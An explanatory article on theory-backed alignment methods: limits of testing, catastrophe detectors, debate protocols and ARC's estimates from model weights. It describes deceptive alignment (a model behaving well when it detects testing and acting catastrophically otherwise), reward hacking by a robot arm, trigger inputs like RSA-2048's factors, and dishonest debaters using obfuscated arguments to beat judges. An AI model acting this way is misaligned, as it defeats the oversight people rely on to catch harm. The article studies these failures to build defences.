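# Aligning AI systems with human intent by methods backed by theory: outside checks and prediction from model weights

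## Why is testing not enough, and what do the two approaches offer instead?

AI alignment is the field in which researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Most current methods are empirical. Developers train a model, test it and correct the faults they find. Some researchers are looking for methods backed by a mathematical argument that shows why the method should work and under which conditions. These methods fall into two families. In the first, people set up checks around the model without looking inside it, such as a debate between two AI systems before a human judge. The checks are designed so that a model gains nothing by behaving badly. In the second, people examine the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. They use the weights to try to predict how the model will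 behave on inputs that nobody has tested.

### Intent alignment and the usual way of training for it

Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, gave the usual definition of intent alignment in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. A system has intent alignment if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition covers a system's aims but not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer, mistakenly believing that the employer likes them, is still aligned. ARC describes the goal more concretely, as training models to be helpful and honest where they might otherwise manipulate and deceive. Neither wording is exact, because researchers haven't settled what it means for a neural network to "try" to do something, and "what you want" is almost as hard to define.

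The standard way to train for this property is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it, people judge a model's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) on those judgments, then use it to steer the first model towards outputs that people would approve. The method is cheap enough to have become a default step in building language models. It relies on two strong assumptions, that the human raters can recognise good work and that the reward model represents their preferences accurately.

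The first assumption can fail even on a simple task. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman (2023) recalls an experiment in which OpenAI researchers tried to teach a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Training had rewarded the appearance of success, which was easier to produce than an actual grasp.

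More training of the same kind may not fix the problem. In his August 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. He warns that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still pursue reward but are better at avoiding the penalty. He guesses that existing alignment and control methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. On that estimate they will probably hold, so he is arguing for new theory as a backup.

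### What a clean test record shows

Suppose developers run a model on N inputs and see no failure. Statisticians have a rule for this situation. Let p be the unknown chance of failure on any one input, so that the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record, which means solving

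(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/N. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/N. Doctors have long used the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article written mainly for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling an operation safe because no patient has been harmed yet.

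Testing is harder to rely on for AI systems because they are used so often. Ten thousand clean tests lower the ceiling on the failure rate to 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, that ceiling still allows 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. Lowering the ceiling to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A translation tool would not be held back over 300,000 clumsy sentences. But Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about behaviour that must never occur in the real world, which is how ARC defines "catastrophic". Its example is an AI engineering assistant that suggests building a doomsday device.

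The 3/N figure holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure is constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule, from a business statistics textbook. Real use seldom meets the second condition, because the inputs a model receives in use differ from those on which developers trained or tested it. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they call the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution. After a shift, the failure rate may be different, and the old tests put no upper limit on it. Christiano argues that people who do not know why a network works cannot know which changes to its inputs will stop it working, so they cannot list the dangerous shifts in advance and test for each.

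Deceptive alignment is the worst case of such a shift. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training but would behave badly in other circumstances. For instance, ARC's engineering assistant might offer only sound designs while its inputs look like training, then switch to the doomsday device once it could cause real harm. Its failures would be concentrated in exactly the inputs that the tests leave out. Christiano says this could develop in more capable models, and he does not claim that today's models have such long-term plans. But he says AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them, which is one ingredient of deceptive alignment.

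Developers can also use adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that provoke catastrophic behaviour and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do so. The Alignment Research Center lists several ways this could fall short: ordinary users might enter kinds of input that the red team never tried, attackers might put more resources into the search than the red team did, or the model might behave well whenever an input looks like part of a test. There are also inputs that no red team can produce. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post by Eric Neyman, gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody has factored it.

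Testing, red-teaming and human feedback are all black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC argues that researchers can construct fairly plausible cases, such as deceptive alignment, in which black-box methods would fail and white-box methods would have more of a chance.

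### A simple scheme with two gaps

Neyman's post also contains a scheme that shows where the difficulties lie. Take a model M that turns an input x into an output M(x). Build a catastrophe detector C that looks at an output and scores it 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The detector might consist of many copies of a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5, working together to investigate whether M is up to anything suspicious. Then choose a probability distribution D over inputs and consider the expected score,

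E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Because every score is 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the detector flags an output. During training, one process acts as an automated red team by adjusting D to raise this probability, while another adjusts M to lower it. If all goes well, even a determined search will find no inputs that give the trained model a noticeable chance of catastrophe.

Neyman considers this a good starting point but an incomplete plan, because it has two gaps. The detector will be imperfect, and a model smarter than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector scores as harmless. This is the same problem as with the robot arm, but with higher stakes. Training does not discourage such outputs, because an undetected catastrophe gets the same score of 0 as honest work.

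The second gap would remain even if the detector were perfect, because developers would still have to compute the average over D. They could estimate it by drawing random inputs from D, running the model on them and counting the catastrophes. But if catastrophes occur once in a billion inputs, a sample of a million will contain none 99.9% of the time. The measured score is then zero, and training has nothing to correct. The Alignment Research Center notes that the detector may take far longer to run than the model itself, which could make it impractical to check every output once the model is in use. If the detector were fast enough to check them all, developers could block catastrophic outputs as they arose, and the second gap would matter much less.

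Medicine has a close parallel. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug studies, tells them to ask how thoroughly any study that reports no harm checked for it, how many patients the study followed, and for how long.

Outside checks are mainly meant to improve the judgment that C supplies. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* illustrates this with an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child cannot assess the candidates, but might get them to criticise one another until only basic factual claims are left to verify. Researchers call this scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system, usually with help from other AI systems, when the supervisor cannot fully check its work alone.

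Estimates from weights are meant to address the second gap, and untested inputs more generally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the hope of inferring from the learned algorithm itself how often rare and unacceptable behaviour will occur, without a single example of it. Deceptive alignment might be a favourable case. A deceptively aligned model that is very good at telling tests from real use will still, very occasionally, confuse the two. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model would almost never take one by accident. ARC concludes that the deceptive model's probability of catastrophe, though tiny, should be well above the benign model's, and that even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish them. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI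 makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

Matching families to gaps is a reading aid, and not all researchers divide the work this way. ARC hopes to close both gaps. For the first, it wants to explain why C normally returns 0 and then flag any input on which C returns 0 for an unusual reason, an idea it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. According to the same 2026 account, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In the meantime, the estimates still depend on good judgment, because a probability computed from C inherits every mistake that C makes, and ARC does not currently know how to build a detector with the properties it needs. Dung and Mai instead sort alignment techniques into four groups, with debate under scalable oversight. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* separates "behavioral science", the study and control of what AI systems do, from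 tools that make their internal workings more transparent.

### What a theorem about alignment contains

A theoretical guarantee consists of a set of assumptions, a result that follows if they hold, and the resources needed to obtain that result. The 3/N rule, for example, assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate, puts a ceiling on that rate with 95% confidence, and requires N runs of the model. Judging what such a result is worth for a real system means examining all three parts, though disagreement is usually about the assumptions.

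*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes an outside check. Its motivating case is a language model that drafts a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Whether a passage is right depends on human judgment, and no developer can pay experts to read every draft in full. The paper therefore sets out a protocol in which two AI systems exchange messages under fixed rules and a verifier then reaches a verdict.

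A theorem has to represent the human mathematically, and here it does so with an oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a device that answers any question of a given form in one step, and its inner workings are ignored. The human-judgment oracle represents a person who answers small questions, such as whether one sentence of the contract is sound. In the more realistic version of the model, its answers vary at random because people do not always answer the same question the same way.

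The guarantee consists of two properties. Completeness means that if a claim is true, the honest debater wins with at least some probability c, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that if a claim is false, the debater defending it wins with at most some probability s, however it argues. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, even when the dishonest side has unlimited computing time. The gap between c and s can be modest, because the developers can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If the right side has a two-thirds chance of winning each independent debate, it wins a best-of-three contest about 74% of the time, and further repetition can bring that figure as close to 100% as the developers want.

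Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the debaters' computing time, the verifier's computing time, and the number of questions put to the oracle. The questions are the scarcest resource, since a real person must spend time on each one the verifier asks during training. In their main result, that number stays constant however large the task grows, so a human rater would see the same small number of sentences from a ten-page contract as from a thousand-page one. The main assumption, which is stronger than it may look, is that the debating models can write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis, however lengthy, could have judged correct. The theorem does not cover conclusions that a model reaches by a route it cannot put into words.

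White-box results have the same three parts: assumptions about the network and its inputs, a guaranteed limit on the error of an estimate, and the computing time required. ARC's most general statement of this kind, the matching sampling principle, is so far a conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the model, an estimator working from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

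These statements concern verdicts and error bounds, not what a system is trying to do. Getting from them to intent alignment takes an informal argument that the mathematics does not cover. Dung and Mai point out that a method can therefore come with a proof of safety and still fail. The formal definition of safety may be too narrow to cover some catastrophes, as when every sentence shown to a rater is sound but the harm comes from something no rater was asked about. Or the provably safe system may perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

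## How can a weak judge check the work of a stronger system?

Some problems are much harder to solve than to check. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find a setting of yes-or-no variables that meets every condition on a list. A hundred variables have about 10^30 possible settings, and no known method is fast for every list. Checking a proposed setting takes only one pass down the list. If a much stronger system claims that a valid setting exists and supplies one, a weak judge can therefore verify the claim without trusting the system.

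A "no" is harder to check, because a system that reports that no setting works usually can't give a short proof, and the judge would have to do the original search. Many claims that people would want an AI system to vouch for are of this kind, such as that a plan has no serious flaw or that no better option exists. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes getting the missing evidence from a second AI system that tries to prove the first one wrong.

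### Adding an opponent

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two AI systems see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers "Alaska". The other, Bob, answers "Bali", which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

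The judge never hears most of the considerations relevant to the choice. A debater who switches to a new line of argument, for instance by proposing Hawaii, loses, so each debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well, because then each has steered the debate towards the point that most damages the other's case.

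Irving and colleagues measured how much the opponent adds by replacing the human judge with a computer program and applying complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the same tools to study when supervision schemes are provably impossible and how large their errors can be. The judge program, H, must be fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). It reads the question q and any statements from the debaters, then outputs yes or no.

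Working alone, H can settle only the problems in the class P, those that a fast program can solve. If Alice may supply a statement x, the answer is yes when there is an x for which H(q, x) is yes. This gives the class NP, which includes satisfiability. If Bob may then reply with y, the answer is yes when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is yes.

Alice now wins only if her statement holds up against every reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every" to this condition. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem.

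Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge under whom perfect play leads to the right answer. The proof relies on the fact that a computation with limited memory may run for an astronomical number of steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is short. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 2^100 steps ends in "yes". She must state what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation does not run as she says, and her opponent Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) find the same idea in 1981 work by Chandra and others on "alternating" computing machines.

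*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that covering PSPACE in this sense means that a person who already knew the model was playing optimally could trust what it said. It does not mean that the judge can verify every answer.

### A disputed sum, move by move

To illustrate the halving, suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of eight numbers: 14, 9, 23, 5, 17, 8, 12 and 31. The true total is 119, but Alice says 129. The judge will do only one addition at a time.

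Alice must say how her total of 129 divides between the first four numbers and the last four. The judge will see a mismatch if her two parts don't add up to 129, so at least one part must be false. She gives the correct 51 for the first four and 78 for the last four, which actually add up to 68. Bob has done the sum himself and disputes the 78. Alice now has to divide 78 between the pair 17 and 8 and the pair 12 and 31. She says 35 and 43, and Bob disputes the 35. The judge adds 17 and 8, gets 25, and Alice loses.

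| Numbers in dispute | Alice's claim | True sum | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 129 | 119 | Alice splits it into 51 + 78 |
| 17, 8, 12, 31 | 78 | 68 | Alice splits it into 35 + 43 |
| 17, 8 | 35 | 25 | The judge adds the pair |

Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but the surplus of 10 must appear somewhere in every split, so Bob can follow it. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false part to dispute. The judge did three additions instead of seven. With 2^20 numbers, slightly more than a million, the judge would do 20 additions.

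### What the honest side has to compute

Bob's part was easy because anyone can add eight numbers. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to a harder task, counting the primes below 2^n. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and Bob disputes one of the halves. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 200 this takes about 200 rounds. But an honest Alice would have to count the primes before her opening statement, and the fastest method the paper cites needs roughly 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Bob would need to do a comparable amount of work to know which half contained an error.

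The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem's guarantee for the honest debater no longer holds when computing power is limited, and a dishonest debater may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the honest side can't find in time. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also object to the theorem's starting point. They argue that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it, and that AI systems' advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in what the systems have learned about the world.

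The halving method is also limited to deterministic computations, in which every step has exactly one correct result, as Irving and colleagues mention in a footnote. That excludes human judgments, which can vary even when the question is the same.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to remove both restrictions in their work on doubly-efficient debate, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The debate is called doubly efficient because the judge does little work and the honest debater does not much more than it would take to carry out the task once. The dishonest debater may still compute without limit.

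The task is a plan of T steps, some of which require human judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the plan, the AI system finds the studies, discards any with a clear methodological flaw, and runs a statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires a query to the human-judgment oracle.

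If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short. Alice writes out every step of the computation. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only the parts of Alice's record that this step depends on. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. The judge asks a human rater at most one question.

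This version relies on cross-examination, a rule that Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. A debater or the judge may question a separate copy of either debater, which can't see what the others have said. The judge may also read selected parts of the record and skip the rest. Copies that can't confer have more trouble keeping a false story consistent. The rule is easy to apply to language models, because developers can delete the earlier messages from a model's input and ask again. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use halving instead, and the judge must read a full snapshot of the computation's memory in each round.

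When human answers vary, a step has no single correct answer, so in this protocol Alice gives a probability instead. Each step runs as follows.

1. Alice states the probability that the answer to this step is yes, given the steps so far. For one caffeine study, she might say that a rater would find a clear flaw with probability 3/4.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1 that neither of them controls. Each side supplies a number through cross-examination, without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.55 give 1.17 and then 0.17. If either side picks its number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random too.
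3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer to the step is yes. Since 0.17 is below 0.75, the plan continues as if a rater had found the study flawed.
4. Bob may stop the debate. The judge then puts this one question to human raters many times and compares the share of yes answers with the probability that Alice stated. If the gap reaches a fixed margin, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob does.

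If Bob never stops the debate, the answer to the last step is the verdict.

Alice loses if she lies about any probability by a large amount, because Bob will stop the debate and the raters' answers will expose her. If Bob stops the debate when Alice is honest, he loses. But Alice could still misstate every probability by too little for anyone to detect, and these small errors could add up over thousands of steps.

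### Small errors in many steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly the outcome depends on the individual answers. A plan is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most some amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K times that amount. A plan with a single question has K = 1.

Other plans are much more fragile. Suppose a legal contract, the paper's motivating example, has 1,000 sentences and passes only if a rater approves every one. The contract is certain to pass if each approval is certain, but its probability of passing drops to 0.999^1000, or about 37%, if each approval has probability 0.999. A change of 0.001 in each approval probability therefore changes the probability of passing by about 0.632, so K is at least 632. The researcher can sometimes make such a plan less fragile. If the plan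 asks about each sentence 101 times and takes the majority verdict, K falls below 3, because the raters' probabilities would have to change a great deal before the outcome did. This makes the plan 101 times longer, but the debaters do the extra work.

The protocol sets a precision parameter d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number. If Bob plays honestly, he will almost certainly stop the debate whenever one of Alice's probabilities is wrong by 3/(4d) or more. The probabilities he leaves unchallenged are then all within 1/d of the correct values. By the Lipschitz condition, Alice's remaining errors can together shift the probability of the final answer by at most K/d ≤ 1/150. After allowing for sampling errors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and that a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is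 false.

### What the judge's check costs

The judge's margin in step 4 is 1/(4d). With K = 1, d is 150 and the margin is 1/600, so raters must confirm Alice's 75% to within about 0.17 percentage points. To reach that precision, the protocol requires 192 × d² × log 100 answers.

The logarithm is the natural one, as the proof makes clear. It relies on the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true probability. In the paper's version, the chance that N answers miss the truth by s or more is below 2e^(−s²N/3). The judge needs an accuracy of s = 1/(8d), half the margin. Putting in N = 192 × d² × log 100 gives an error chance of 2e^(−log 100), which is 2% if the logarithm is natural. For K = 1 the judge therefore needs

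192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

Even a task of a trillion steps needs no more answers than that, and they all concern the one step at which Bob stopped the debate. At ten seconds each, though, they would take about 55,000 hours. The number of answers also grows with the square of K, to about 80 million for K = 2 and 2 billion for K = 10.

The judge could instead carry out the plan directly, with at most T questions. For large T, debate needs fewer questions only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the stated constants and K = 1, it needs fewer only on tasks that contain more than about 20 million questions. A sharper calculation, using the usual bell-curve approximation, lowers the number of answers needed for the same accuracy to about 2 million, but the number is large mainly because the margin is narrow, and a sharper calculation would not change that. *Stochastic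 doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean 4 can verify. Its constants are somewhat different, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers in doubt to trust those.

In practice, developers would probably not collect millions of human answers for one verdict. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people would need to judge only some of the debates. The guarantee would then depend, however, on how accurate the model's predictions are.

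The requirement is even stricter for an honest debater, who must know the raters' probabilities to within 1/(8d) at every step. For K = 1, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the formal model, a debater learns these probabilities by consulting the oracle tens of millions of times per step. In a real system, consulting the oracle means that the AI uses what it learned in training to predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems' skill, and they leave open whether a roughly correct understanding of human judgment would be enough.

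The result also extends to tasks for which nobody has written a plan. The researcher can ask whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice then proposes a plan and a justification for it. Checking the justification becomes part of the computation under debate, and the judge does the same amount of work. After training, the system still runs the debate, but without people taking part, and its users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

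### Why the proofs must hold relative to an oracle

Shamir showed in 1992 that one untrusted party can convince a fast judge of any true statement in PSPACE, if the judge can ask random questions. This appears to make the second debater unnecessary.

Shamir's method requires an algebraic formula for every step of the computation. It turns logical formulas into algebra, so that "x and y" becomes x × y and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The judge then asks for the value of the formula at randomly chosen numbers such as 17, which almost always exposes a false claim. But no such formula exists for a step that consists of asking a person whether a sentence is misleading. The person can answer yes or no, but can't say what the answer would be if the truth value of an earlier statement were 17.

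A proof relativises if it still holds when all the parties may consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about single untrusted parties become false once a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. The halving argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on how each step is computed. When Alice and Bob have narrowed their dispute to one step, the judge asks the oracle about that step. This is the mathematical reason for having two debaters when nobody can write down the judge's standards as a formula.

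A proof must relativise, but one that does can still assume too much of the debaters, as the 2018 theorem does. If human judgment has structure that a protocol can use, one party may be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-party protocols for computations that consult an oracle. According to Li and colleagues, such results hold when the computation can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers or when the oracle has a simple algebraic form. The first condition resembles the Lipschitz condition and seems more plausible for human judges than the second.

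### How little the judge has to read

The effort required of a human judge also depends on how much of the debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity (DQC) of a problem as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read from the input and the debate to reach the right verdict every time. The debate itself may be any length.

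The basic construction uses a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge then reads that gate's number and Alice's values for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. With 2^20 gates, that is 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate.

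The main theorem extends this to everything that an efficient debate can decide. For inputs of n bits,

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The left side is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of reasonable length for each input length. The right side contains every yes-or-no problem f for which the judge needs to read only some constant multiple of log n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that reading so few bits is enough by taking an ordinary debate and having Alice also write out how the judge would reach a verdict. Bob then points to one alleged mistake in what she wrote, and the judge checks only that.

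No protocol can do much better, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the bits before it, can look at no more than about 2^k different places across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random whom and what to check saves at most about three bits.

In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is close to the lower limit, since log₂ of a million is about 19.9. The upper limit depends on the constant in front of log n. If the original judge's reasoning needs a circuit of n² gates, the construction gives 43 bits, and for n³ gates it gives 63, both still tiny for an input of that size.

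These query counts are not comparable with the 19.9 million answers in the noisy protocol, because a query here is one bit that the judge reads without error. The judge follows fixed logical rules, and the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries are enough when the debaters' computing power is limited, and how many queries a debate would need if some of its steps depended on human values.

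## What happens when an argument is too large to check?

In the disputed sum, Bob could trace Alice's error because he could add up each half himself. Often he can't check the parts of an argument this way. He may know that her conclusion is false but not which of her supporting claims is wrong. If he guesses, he will usually pick a true claim, and the judge will rule for Alice. Researchers call this kind of false argument an obfuscated argument. The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem, but it requires Alice to write out every step, which splitting claims was supposed to make unnecessary.

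### What the human debates showed

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The researchers hired judges online, choosing people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems themselves.

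At first, dishonest debaters relied on evasion and vague wording. A debater might make an ambiguous statement and later settle on whichever meaning helped. Cross-examination countered this, and Barnes and Christiano added rules against other tricks. But a dishonest debater could still support a false answer with many plausible claims, only a few of them wrong, and an equally knowledgeable opponent could not tell which ones. The researchers found they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

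The report gives worked examples but no win rates, and no one had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Skilled people arguing about physics could clearly use the tactic, but how often it would succeed elsewhere was unknown.

### Why neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing any of its factors. In their example, Alice claims that it has no factors. She picks a number X and says there is no factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. If Bob could reliably tell which one, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he had factored the number. Neither debater can do that, but Alice doesn't need to, because she can split whichever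 range Bob disputes again.

The report also contains a recipe from formal logic for defending any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, such as that some far-off digit of pi is even. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So if the digit is even, her second claim is false, and if it is odd, her first claim is false. Exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. She can defend each claim the same way with a new unsettled statement, giving four claims, of which exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

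Judges can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims before they had expanded even half of it. The two debaters' probabilities for any single claim were no further apart than about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Whichever debater is honest, the judge sees one vouch for a complicated argument and the other insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct even if the argument is dishonest.

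Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. This is possible if the argument is small enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning that it holds up unless many of its claims are wrong. Debaters with limited computing power would then reach only the complexity class MA, which is far below PSPACE. MA consists of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that can be checked quickly with the help of random choices. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

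### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job than finding the false claim. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and gives no chance that all ten are true. Alice has to pick a claim on which his estimate is wrong. She will probably pick a true one, and on that claim his estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she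 obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so her reward is very small.

The full protocol begins with Alice answering yes or no to the main question and Bob giving his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is higher on average the closer Bob's probability is to her answer. Each round then runs as follows.

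1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a fixed number of sub-claims, q.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the sub-claims. This also fixes his probability for each sub-claim on its own.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a simple agreed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains, on average, if Bob's new numbers contradict his old one in the direction that she named. She loses if they contradict it in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the reverse of hers.
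5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

An honest Alice wins because Bob can't sustain a lie through every round. If he denies a true claim, he can keep his estimates consistent only by also denying something that supports it. Eventually he must either switch to honest estimates, which contradict his earlier ones, or face the human judge. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round, so Alice's gain when he is caught outweighs all her earlier losses. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob gains 1/256 from a completely false opening estimate and later loses at least 1/64 because of it.

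### The stability condition

This accounting fails if Bob can move from a lie to the truth in steps so small that he is barely penalized. Suppose Alice's ten claims are all true. Bob can lower the probability of each by only ten percentage points and still claim it is certain that one of the ten is false, and therefore that her conclusion is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors depend on one another. An argument with a low ρ is robust. For ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to change.

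The first version of the paper stated the condition in this definition using conditional probabilities, in which the chance of one sub-claim depends on whether others are true. Its main theorem contained an error, which Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired. The July 2026 version instead uses each sub-claim's probability taken on its own.

To win honestly, Alice needs a stable split and must know the right answer to every sub-claim that could come up. Bob needs neither to defeat a false argument. So when a true claim has only fragile arguments, the protocol errs towards rejecting it. This makes the system less useful but does not let a dishonest Alice win.

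### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns average payoffs. With d rounds, an honest Alice who meets both conditions can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is an error term that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Alice does best by being right as often as she can. But the average is over a distribution of questions, and on any one question the wrong answer may have the higher payoff.

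Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's workload as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only when q, the number of sub-claims, is small. The number of times Bob may need to consult Alice's strategy grows as 2^(3q), a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. The number of consultations also grows as 1/η², and η must be well below 1/ρ^(d+1) for honest and dishonest play to earn visibly different amounts.

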